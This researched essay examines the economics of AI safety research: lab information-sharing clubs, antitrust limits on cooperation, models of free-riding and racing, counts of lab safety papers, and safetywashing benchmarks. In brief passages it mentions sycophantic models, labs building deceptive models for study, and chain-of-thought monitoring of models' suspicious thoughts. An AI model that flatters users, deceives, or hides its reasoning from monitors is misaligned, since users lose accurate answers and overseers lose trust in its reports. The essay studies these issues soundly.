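Anthropic has promised evaluators similar access. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece that opposes Amodei's plans, says Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The article also questions METR's independence because of personal ties between one of METR's funders and Anthropic's leadership.

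### Could labs pool their research?

In 2019 Askell and colleagues proposed that companies work together on shared research problems. Their suggestions included methods for mathematically proving that an AI system behaves as intended, joint datasets for safety research, agreement on which benchmarks to use, and defences against fake images and video. They thought joint work would also build trust, since each company would know more about what the others were doing.

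They warned that managers may not want to publish some results early, or at all, that data and code are often hard to separate from a company's product plans, and that some systems are too sensitive to study jointly. The Forum's test datasets are fairly close to what they had in mind, but none of the seven arrangements sets up a joint project among rivals to develop alignment methods.

Their paper also has a formula that helps explain this. It concerns whether a company keeps up its safety standards when a competitor might not, but it works for sharing too. Let p be the chance, in one lab's view, that the other lab will share. Let a be the value to the first lab if both share, b if only it shares, c if only the other does, and d if neither does. Sharing is worthwhile if

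p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

For jailbreaks, suppose a = 3, b = −1, c = 2 and d = 0. c is lower than a because a lab that keeps a jailbreak secret leaves its rival's model open to an attack that could harm everyone. The condition becomes 4p − 1 > 2p, so the lab should share if it thinks the other lab is more than 50% likely to share.

For a valuable alignment method, a lab loses more by sharing alone and gains more by holding back, so suppose that b = −2 and c = 4. The condition is now 5p − 2 > 4p, which would require p to be above 2. No amount of trust is enough. (The values are invented, and labs that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because each can retaliate if the other holds back.)

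Evaluators inside labs could raise p, because they can check whether a company keeps its promises without passing its methods to competitors. But with the second set of values, more trust wouldn't help. Someone would have to change the payoffs, for example by paying labs to contribute or by limiting the joint project to work with little commercial value.

### Is it legal for competitors to cooperate?

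The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn the most obvious kinds, such as price fixing. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

The legal risk depends on what the labs agree to do. Felstead discusses several kinds of cooperation, which the law treats quite differently:

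- Congress exempted the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law in 2015. Some AI safety research might fall within the wording, but this is uncertain.
- Joint research can qualify for a law under which courts apply the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. This law covers the exchange of research information, so it could protect a joint alignment project.
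- A joint decision to pause development is the riskiest, because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output. The joint research law excludes such agreements.

Companies can't be sure which collaborations a court would allow under antitrust law. Federal agencies used to publish guidelines that described some collaborations as legally safe, but withdrew them in December 2024. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) proposes new guidelines that cover AI safety, and notes that labs can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Felstead also warns that fear of antitrust action may deter clearly beneficial cooperation.

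This uncertainty matters most for agreements to slow down. Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated pause before Amodei's September essay, and Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent it, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. In the essay, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

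Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, told journalists that no waiver was necessary and that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Lehane gave no details of that work.

OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than it seems. Amodei linked the need for government help to particular kinds of coordination, and his plan included joint limits on the rate of AI progress. Altman was talking about assuring the public that companies meet consistent safety requirements. Companies can do much of that separately, by letting evaluators in, or together through a standards body, which carries less legal risk than agreeing to slow down.

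On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, making their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their evidence includes Amodei's essay and the supportive replies from the heads of the other three companies on the same day. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several labs, about the pressure not to slow down alone.

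The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They don't object if a company slows down on its own. To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public statements of support for an essay may not be enough.

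The lawsuit is about the pace of development, so it doesn't directly threaten the exchange of jailbreaks or joint research. The loss of competitive edge is a better explanation than antitrust law for why labs keep alignment methods to themselves. Antitrust law seems unlikely to be the main reason because it is fairly lenient towards joint research, and a lab that wanted rivals to have a method could publish it.

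Legislation would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies obeying the same law don't need an agreement with one another. Amodei called regulation the most effective way to slow the frontier, since it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. In a second essay, which thezvi discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), he listed five elements he thinks effective legislation needs. But President Trump has rejected calls to slow development.

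### Do these clubs protect the leaders?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the smaller AI company Cohere, argues that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them stay ahead. If they write the standards, they can choose rules that suit their own methods and leave everyone else to adapt. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposal, calling it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

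Buchanan's theory gives this objection some support. Existing members benefit from admitting a newcomer only if they gain more than they lose, and a small competitor brings little information and could take some of their customers. Left to themselves, the leading labs would probably choose a smaller club than would be best for the public. People turned away from a swimming club can build their own pool, which limits the harm, but a start-up can't easily replace information about attacks that only the largest labs see.

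The usual reply is that the strictest rules would apply only to the largest developers. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed binding regulation for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants to review these thresholds at least once a year and eventually base them on what models can do. A small company would not have to pay for audits and reports until it reached the thresholds.

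This answers the complaint about costs better than the complaint about who writes the rules. The thresholds also come from proposed legislation, and the planned Standards Authority could choose different ones. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest summary of The Information's report, the authority's first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. They could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that these developers would then face rules they had no part in writing.

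Another reply is that clubs can include more companies. The Forum has said it wants to share with other frontier companies, and the Standards Authority hasn't decided who can join. If the Authority's standards are public, a company like Cohere could follow them without joining. But it would still have to pay for any audits its customers demanded, and its competitors would have decided what those audits cover.

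## How does excludability change the incentive to free-ride?

Openness can leave labs with more safety knowledge or less, depending on how much each lab cuts its own spending when it can use the others' work. The small model below illustrates this with invented numbers.

### Three labs that only want to be safe

Suppose that three identical labs each spend x on safety research. Each can also use a fraction θ, the spillover share, of what each rival produces. The knowledge available to lab 1 is

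S₁ = x₁ + θ(x₂ + x₃)

and the same goes for the other two. Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, added up own and borrowed research in this way for firms that do research to cut their costs. Each lab's payoff is

ln S − x

The logarithm gives knowledge diminishing returns, so that going from one unit to two is worth as much as going from two to four. The labs' spending then follows in three steps:

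1. One more unit of spending costs 1 and adds one unit to the lab's own S, which is worth 1/S. The lab stops spending when 1/S = 1, so it stops at S = 1.
2. Identical labs spend the same amount, so S = x + 2θx = (1 + 2θ)x.
3. Setting this equal to 1 gives x = 1/(1 + 2θ).

If the labs chose their spending to maximise their joint payoff, they would also count the 2θ units that the other two gain from each unit one lab produces. Another unit would be worth (1 + 2θ)/S, so they would keep spending until S = 1 + 2θ. Each lab would spend 1, whatever the value of θ.

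| Spillover share θ | Each lab's spending x | Total spending | Knowledge S per lab | S with joint decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With full openness, the labs don't each have to pay for the same knowledge. They spend a third as much as under secrecy and know just as much, so each lab's payoff rises from −1 to −0.33. If every lab had kept spending 1, each payoff would have risen to 0.10. By free-riding, the labs therefore miss out on about 39% of what they could have gained from openness.

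The burden can also be very uneven. Suppose research is fully open and one lab values knowledge twice as much as the others, so its payoff is 2 ln S − x. It spends 2, and the other two spend nothing because they already have more knowledge than they would have paid for. A large lab with a lot to lose from an accident might end up funding all the research in this way.

### What changes when safety wins customers

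To include the competitive edge that a lab gets from safer models, add k times the difference between its S and its rivals' average S:

ln S − x + k(S − rivals' average S)

Another unit of spending raises the lab's own S by 1 and each rival's by θ. The lab's lead grows by 1 − θ, which is worth k(1 − θ). The lab now stops when

1/S + k(1 − θ) = 1

and since S is still (1 + 2θ)x, each lab spends

x = 1 / [(1 + 2θ)(1 − k(1 − θ))]

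This works as long as k(1 − θ) is below 1. Above 1, the edge alone would cover the cost of every extra unit, so spending would have no limit.

With k = 0.5, each lab's safety knowledge, S, is 2 under full secrecy, 1.33 when θ = 0.5, and 1 under full openness. Exclusion now raises S because a lab that can keep its research private can use it to gain customers.

The labs don't benefit from the extra spending. Under secrecy, each of the three spends 2, so none gains a lead, and each gets a payoff of −1.31. They would do better by agreeing to spend 1 each. With k = 0.5, the labs spend more than is jointly best for them when θ is below about 0.28, and less when it is above. People outside the labs may still prefer the higher spending, since they benefit from safer models without paying for the research.

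### Which assumptions matter

The result that S stays at 1 without an edge depends on each unit of research costing the same. The cost per unit may well rise with the amount of research, for example because labs must bid for the few people with the necessary know-how. Suppose research costs x²/2 instead of x. Without an edge, S then rises from 1 under secrecy to 1.41 at θ = 0.5 and 1.73 under full openness, so openness leaves the labs with more knowledge even though they free-ride.

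Rising costs can also reverse the result about exclusion. With k = 0.5, S becomes 1.28 under secrecy, 1.69 at θ = 0.5 and 1.73 under openness. Full secrecy gives a higher S than full openness only if k is above about 1.15. When good researchers are scarce, exclusion therefore raises safety knowledge only if the commercial reward is strong.

In the model, a rival's work is also a perfect substitute for the lab's own. In practice, a lab may need its own experienced team to make a published method work, as the attempts to reproduce alignment papers suggest. Spending on that team then makes other labs' research more useful to the lab, so it has less reason to cut that spending. Free-riding would be more of a problem for a tool that works as soon as someone downloads it.

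When research is open, adding labs widens the gap between what each lab spends and what would be best for them jointly. With n labs and no edge, each spends 1/(1 + (n − 1)θ), so ten labs with fully open research (θ = 1) would spend 0.1 each, the same total as one lab alone. They would do best jointly if each spent 1, which would give every lab ten units of knowledge.

The size of k depends on what customers notice and care about, so it is probably larger for research on everyday reliability than for research on rare disasters. One commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* compared a lab that advertises lower existential risk to a company that promises a tenth of its revenue to climate charities. The commenter also pointed out that labs can share safety research with each other for free. Customers who care about the shared risk would then have little reason to prefer a lab that keeps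 its methods private.

### When a lab would share finished work

So far θ has been fixed, but a lab can often choose whether to share a method after paying for it. Suppose each unit of knowledge a rival gains is worth m to the lab that shares it, because a safer rival is less likely to cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. m would be higher still if a well-publicised accident could put customers off AI in general.

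If the lab shares one unit with both rivals, it gains 2m. The rivals' average S rises by 1, which costs the lab k of its edge. The lab shares when

2m > k, or m > k/2

With k = 0.5, the lab shares if m is above 0.25. The same rule applies to sharing with only one rival, because the lab gains m and the rivals' average rises by half a unit. But if customers compared the lab only with its best rival, the lab would lose the full k by sharing with one rival and nothing more by sharing with the other, so it would share with both or neither.

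Some research does badly on both sides of the rule. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that rivals could apply dual-use results to capabilities but not to safety, which would raise k and could make m negative. Jailbreaks usually do better on both sides, which may be why some labs already exchange them. Labs can also have other motives for sharing, such as getting feedback from outside users, which *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) lists as a benefit of open source projects.

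If m is below k/2, each lab keeps its work private whatever the others do, even though all three might gain from an exchange. With k = 0.5 and m = 0, each lab has 2 units under secrecy. If all three shared their work, each could have up to 6 units, depending on how much their findings overlapped. They would all gain equally, so no lab's competitive edge would change. A club that shared work only with members who contributed could arrange this exchange, but a lab that released its work alone would only lose customers.

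The same comparison determines how sharing affects future spending. When a lab also values its rivals' safety at m, it stops spending at

1/S = 1 − k + θ(k − 2m)

If k is 0.5, S is 2 under secrecy whether m is 0.3 or 0.1. Under full openness, S rises to 2.5 if m is 0.3 but falls to 1.25 if m is 0.1. With constant costs, then, labs that would share voluntarily also gain knowledge by sharing, but forcing reluctant labs to share would leave them with less.

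A law that suddenly forced labs to release their finished research could triple what each lab knows. But labs that expected to have to give away their next discoveries too would spend less on research. A regulator that looked only at the immediate effect of the release would miss this later loss and conclude that the law had worked.

### Paying for research and spreading its use

Exclusion helps to pay for research but limits its use. Partly because of this conflict, Arrow expected a market economy to underinvest in research and underuse the results.

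In a hypothetical example, a safety method would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $6 million to the lab that develops it, $5 million to one rival and $2 million to another. Its total value is $13 million, so it is worth developing.

- If rivals can use it for free, the lab gets $6 million of value for $10 million and doesn't develop it.
- If the lab can sell licences at a single price, it does best by charging $5 million. It then gets $11 million in all and goes ahead, but the rival that values the method at $2 million goes without.
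- If the lab can only keep the method secret, it goes ahead if the secret would win it more than $4 million of extra business. Both rivals then go without, which wastes $7 million of benefit.
- If a government pays the $10 million and publishes the method, all three labs use it.

Labs rarely sell licences for alignment methods, so secrecy is the more realistic way for them to recover their costs. Secrecy is also more wasteful for safety methods than for most inventions, because it leaves outsiders exposed to more danger.

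Arrow thought underinvestment would be greatest in basic research, whose main use is as an input to other research. A firm is unlikely to gain much from such work unless it can stop others from using it, but doing so slows the research that would have built on it. Early in a field, researchers also can't easily tell which approach will succeed, so Arrow thought it important to start with a wide variety of studies and use everyone's results to choose each next step. Alignment research probably fits this description well, since researchers still disagree about which methods will work on much more capable models.

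A lab that already dominates the market may have less reason to innovate. Arrow found that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an inventor who sells it to a competitive industry, because the new profits partly replace profits the monopolist already had. For example, an invention that would raise a monopolist's profits from $100 million to $120 million a year is worth only $20 million a year to it. A lab whose customers can't easily leave might similarly gain little from making its model safer. This suggests that exclusion encourages safety research most when it gives a lab a lead that rivals can still threaten.

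Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies that don't seek a profit should finance research, as Britain does with Inspect. But in the three-lab model, outside money can replace the labs' own. Suppose a charity gives every lab 0.3 units of safety knowledge. With no edge and constant costs, each lab still stops at S = 1, so under secrecy it cuts its spending from 1 to 0.7. The gift saves the labs money but makes nobody safer. With costs of x²/2, S rises from 1 to 1.16, an increase of about half the gift.

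*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Companies spend on safety partly because they see warning signs, so charitable work that removes those signs may only replace spending that would have happened anyway. According to the post, this doesn't apply to safety work that has little effect on warning signs, such as ambitious long-shot alignment projects and research on verifying treaties. If so, funders would do best to pay for research that labs weren't going to do themselves, which fits Arrow's point about basic research.

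### When joint decisions lead to more research

Labs could also decide together how much each should spend while still competing for customers. Economists have studied this arrangement since *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) compared two firms that choose their research separately with two that choose it jointly.

In their model, research lowers production costs. If firm 1 does x₁ of research, its cost per unit of output falls by x₁ and its rival's falls by βx₁, where β plays the role of θ. The research itself costs γx₁²/2. The firms first choose their research and then how much to produce. Firm 1 ends up producing

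q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

where a is the highest price any customer would pay, A is the original unit cost, and b is how fast the price falls as output rises.

Cooperation matters because of the term (2β − 1)x₂. The rival's research helps firm 1 by cutting its costs, but it also lets the rival produce more, which lowers the price. The benefit exceeds the harm only when β is above one half. Firms that act separately ignore their effect on each other. Firms that decide jointly take it into account, so they do less research than separate firms when β is below one half and more when it is above.

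The amounts of research per firm are

- separately: (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- jointly: (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The table uses invented values, a − A = 16 and bγ = 4, and includes the amount that would be best for firms and customers together.

| Spillover β | Research decided separately | Research decided jointly | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 2.29 |
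| 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.29 | 8.00 |

Even firms that cooperate on research do less than the socially optimal amount, and with full spillovers they do less than a third of it. If they also set output jointly, they would do more research at high spillovers than firms that cooperate only on research, but they would sell less.

The three-lab model behaves similarly but has a different threshold. Without a competitive edge, joint decisions raise spending for any θ above zero, and with k = 0.5 they raise it when θ is above about 0.28. The threshold of one half therefore depends on how the firms compete and isn't a general rule for AI labs.

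In general, joint spending seems to help most with research that is hard to keep private. In an erratum to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) wrote that spillovers can be high because general research leaks more than work on a specific product, and because partners in a research agreement learn more from each other than outsiders do. At the extreme, firms with a shared laboratory could have a spillover rate (β) of 1. A joint project on basic alignment methods would probably come close to this. By contrast, an agreement on how much each lab spends on secret, product-specific classifiers might only help the labs spend less.

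Felstead also recommends joint safety research to help labs avoid a race to the bottom. Labs might not agree to it on their own, because each would prefer the others to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that compulsory insurance could solve this. According to the paper, labs probably do too little exploratory safety research, because the costs come upfront and others can use the results. If the law required labs to insure through a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), they would in effect have to join a shared research venture. In the three-lab model, with open research and no edge, such a venture could raise S from 1 to 3 by getting each lab to spend 1 instead of 0.33.

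### Labs may use extra safety to go faster

More safety knowledge lowers risk less if labs respond to it by developing AI faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tried to quantify this effect.

The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. They compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

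Safety research steadily adds to a stock of knowledge. At any moment the rate of danger is

λ = [h + kF′]e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having a model as capable as the current one, F′ is the speed of progress, and k here is the danger that each step of progress adds. S is the stock of safety knowledge. In the baseline a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

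Going more slowly gives safety research more time, but a lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total danger by enough. Gan calculates the required reduction as

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month. (The percentage refers to hazard added up over time, which isn't quite the same as percentage points of probability.) If one rule set the same pace for every lab, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough.

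Gan then made safety research more productive, so that the same effort added more knowledge each month.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Computing spent on capability | Risk after labs adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% (the maximum) | 44% |

A 25% improvement in safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. But they race faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. They speed up because waiting another month removes less danger when safety research is better. Across the three improvements in the table, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

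This loss is different from free-riding. Gan fixed each lab's safety effort at 5% of its computing power, so no lab could respond to a rival doing more safety research by cutting its own. If labs could, the total loss might be larger. The faster race also gives labs less reason to share a safety method. In the three-lab model, a lab would share if m were 0.3 and k were 0.5. But if rivals used a quarter of the safety gain to go faster, m would fall to about 0.22, below the threshold of 0.25, and the lab would keep its method private.

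Gan's inputs are scenario assumptions, not measurements of real labs. The 18-month period and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 5% safety share and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The direction of the effect seems more believable than the exact percentages, but even the direction depends on how the race works.

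*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result with two firms. In its model, danger arises only when the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at a constant speed g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Firms can advance without risk by staying level with the threshold. Faster safety progress lets them do so more quickly, so they give up less by holding back.

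Suppose that profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, and that racing carries a constant risk of disaster. If both firms start level at the threshold, they do better by advancing only as fast as safety does when the risk is at least (1 − g) × 10% a year, which is 5% at g = 0.5 and 2% at g = 0.8. But a firm that expects its rival to race may still race too. Fudenberg and Koh found that mutual racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

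The two papers differ mainly in what they assume safety research does. In Gan's model, some danger always remains and better research makes moving fast less dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can choose a completely safe pace. Gan's assumption seems closer to the present situation, because current safety methods reduce particular risks without establishing a pace that everyone knows to be safe.

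Gan also found that openness about capability findings could slow the race. If every lab published these findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. The labs would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, taking 69 months instead of 18, with a 6% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals. If labs published only their safety findings, they would still have the same commercial prize to race for.

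## Do labs invest more in the safety outputs they can keep?

If labs respond to commercial incentives, they should put most of their safety effort into work whose results they can keep or sell, and little into work that helps every lab equally. Labs rarely say how they divide their safety budgets, so researchers usually test this by counting the papers labs publish in each area.

### What three labs published from 2022 to 2024

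In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 that presented technical research that could make large-scale accidents or misuse of AI systems less likely. They found 80, sorted them into 11 areas, and judged how work in each area would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

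| Area | Papers | Likely effect on products |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes models much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, through a better understanding of models |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual inputs | 10 | Lets customers use models for higher-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | May show how to make models more capable |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Could make models less useful |
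| Honesty | 3 | Makes models more reliable |
| Safety by design, such as systems with mathematical proofs of safety | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Little |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little |
| Safe interaction between AI systems | 0 | Helps as companies sell more AI agents |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Little, apart from allowing more uses |

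The four largest areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and work in all four can improve products. Work in five other areas would do little for products or make them worse, and those areas have eight papers in total.

This fits the prediction only loosely, because a lab can't necessarily keep a useful result private. Rivals can read all 80 papers. The counts suggest that labs prefer safety work that improves their own products, whether or not others can copy it. Work on human feedback fits both this explanation and the prediction, because it improves products and labs usually keep the preference data private, though they publish the methods.

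Investment in interpretability is harder to explain by commercial incentives. Anthropic wrote most of the papers in that area, and Delaney and colleagues thought this might reflect the company's history and values more than incentives that all labs share.

Some research areas may be small for reasons unrelated to copying. A lab that builds a deceptive model to study it could alarm the public and encourage regulation. If one of the lab's products later caused an accident, a court might also be more likely to find the lab negligent because it had known about the danger. For safe interaction between AI systems, the problem is that it may be unclear who is at fault when several companies' systems cause an accident together, so each company has less reason to prevent one.

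The count of zero for that area is also too low. DeepMind had published tests of how well AI systems cooperate, but the search missed them because it relied on company websites, first authors and words in titles.

Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, interaction between AI systems and safety by design to remain neglected. They thought companies would do more work on control if outsiders showed it was promising. This seems to have happened, at least for chain-of-thought monitoring, which had no papers of its own in the 2024 count but became a dominant approach by the summer of 2026.

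### How companies compare with universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) offers a larger count that includes both companies and researchers with no product to sell. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these papers, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability.

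The researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half an OpenAI paper. By this count, about a sixth of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with about an eighth of the universities'. Companies therefore don't seem to neglect published safety research as a whole.

The topics differ more. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words linked to particular risks. The last two columns below show their counts divided by each group's total output (1,527 papers for the companies and 3,578 for the universities).

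| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false answers and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

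Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, but about misinformation only a third as often. This roughly fits the prediction. Customers notice when a model writes broken code, but the people who receive phishing emails usually aren't the lab's customers.

The numbers are small, though, so four more company papers on misinformation would raise that rate by half. Only 55% of the accuracy papers and 38% of the misinformation papers the search found counted as safety research. Google DeepMind wrote 969 of the 1,527 company papers, so the company figures mostly describe one firm.

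Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release. They attribute this to both commercial incentives and a philosophy that prioritizes preventing unlikely catastrophes over reducing everyday harm. If they are right about the philosophy, that is evidence against the free-riding prediction. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe, so a lab that cared only about sales would have little reason to prioritize reducing it.

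### What a count of papers misses

The main weakness of both studies is that they count only what labs publish. Let W be the number of papers' worth of work a lab does in an area, and s the share it publishes. The number of papers is then

P = sW

Three papers on honesty could mean that labs did very little work on it, or that they did 30 papers' worth and published a tenth, while two papers on safety by design might be everything they did. These publication shares are hypothetical, but an area can look neglected because labs keep its valuable results private.

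Delaney and colleagues suspected that companies would do more work on honesty because it would make their products better, but might not publish the results. They also thought robustness research was especially likely to stay private, because attackers could learn from it.

A low paper count can be misleading. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderating and filtering model outputs. Yet several of these companies run classifiers that do this for huge numbers of users, so they must do much more work on filtering than they publish.

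Companies may also withhold research because it would embarrass them. Their usage logs, incident reports and internal test results could reveal bias or privacy leaks and might be used in a lawsuit. Independent researchers usually can't see these records, so they can't do the research themselves.

If labs mostly hide work that improves their products, they do even more of it than the papers suggest, and the contrast between 69 papers and eight understates how strongly they favour it. But the counts can't show whether labs neglected honesty.

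It's also hard to measure secrecy by counting published papers. Strauss and colleagues found that the number fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, where managers had begun to restrict publication. But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published less, and they have no chatbot to protect, so part of the decline probably has another cause.

Figures for staff, computing power or spending would avoid this problem, because a lab has to pay for research whether or not it publishes the results. Few such figures are public. Gan, for example, had to assume in a model of the AI race that labs use 5% of their computing power for safety.

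OpenAI made the best-known public promise in July 2023, when it said it would spend four years working on how to align AI systems much more capable than people, using 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and people familiar with the team told Fortune that the team had never received that much computing power. The work was far from anything OpenAI could sell at the time, so the reported shortfall fits the prediction, but it is only one case.

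Even with a full set of accounts, someone would have to decide which spending counts as safety, and Delaney and colleagues point out that no clear line separates safety research from capability research.

### Being able to keep a result and wanting to

The kind of output mostly determines whether a lab can keep a result private, but a lab that can do so may not want to if it would lose little by sharing. Anthropic could have kept its testing tool Petri private but released it. OpenAI warned against penalising a model's suspicious thoughts. It would have found that warning hard to keep secret for long, and it had little reason to try, because it gains if other labs' models stay easy to monitor.

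Research that improves a product gives a lab a reason to do the work and often a reason to hide it. How strong the second reason is depends on where the profit comes from. Suppose a safety method costs $2 million. If it would save a lab $3 million in handling complaints about its model, the lab should pay for it even if every rival copies it the next day. If the $3 million would come from customers who switch from a rival, copying could wipe out the gain, and the lab would want to keep the method secret. (The figures are invented.)

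Training on human feedback makes a model easier to use, which probably brings in profit both from people who had never used a chatbot and from competitors' customers. This may be why labs kept investing in it after the method became public.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

If the same work often improves both safety and products, a lab could present ordinary progress as safety research, a practice known as safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much opportunity labs have to do this by testing whether more capable models automatically do better on safety benchmarks.

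Their method has three steps:

1. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They found the single combination of those scores that varied most between models. It explained about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

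The measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite ones give −1. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two trade places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

Ren and his colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. These are some of the results:

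| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
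| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68, so the first four safety benchmarks are about as closely tied to capability as capability benchmarks are to one another. A lab can raise its scores on those four by training a larger model, which it would want to do anyway. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so somebody has to work on that problem separately.

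Small changes in how researchers measure something can change the answer. One measure of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while another had a correlation of only 0.20. The first is useful for comparing two versions of the same model, but a lab that used it to compare different models would mostly be measuring which one knew more.

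Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should aim at goals that tests can separate from general capability. Alignment researchers typically reply that what a model can do is different from whether people can direct it, and that a very capable model might pursue the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues answer that if so, the usual alignment benchmarks don't capture the difference. This seems right, but it is a better argument against the benchmarks than against alignment research. A correlation across models also doesn't show that a particular safety method makes a model more capable, or that a lab would want to keep the method private.

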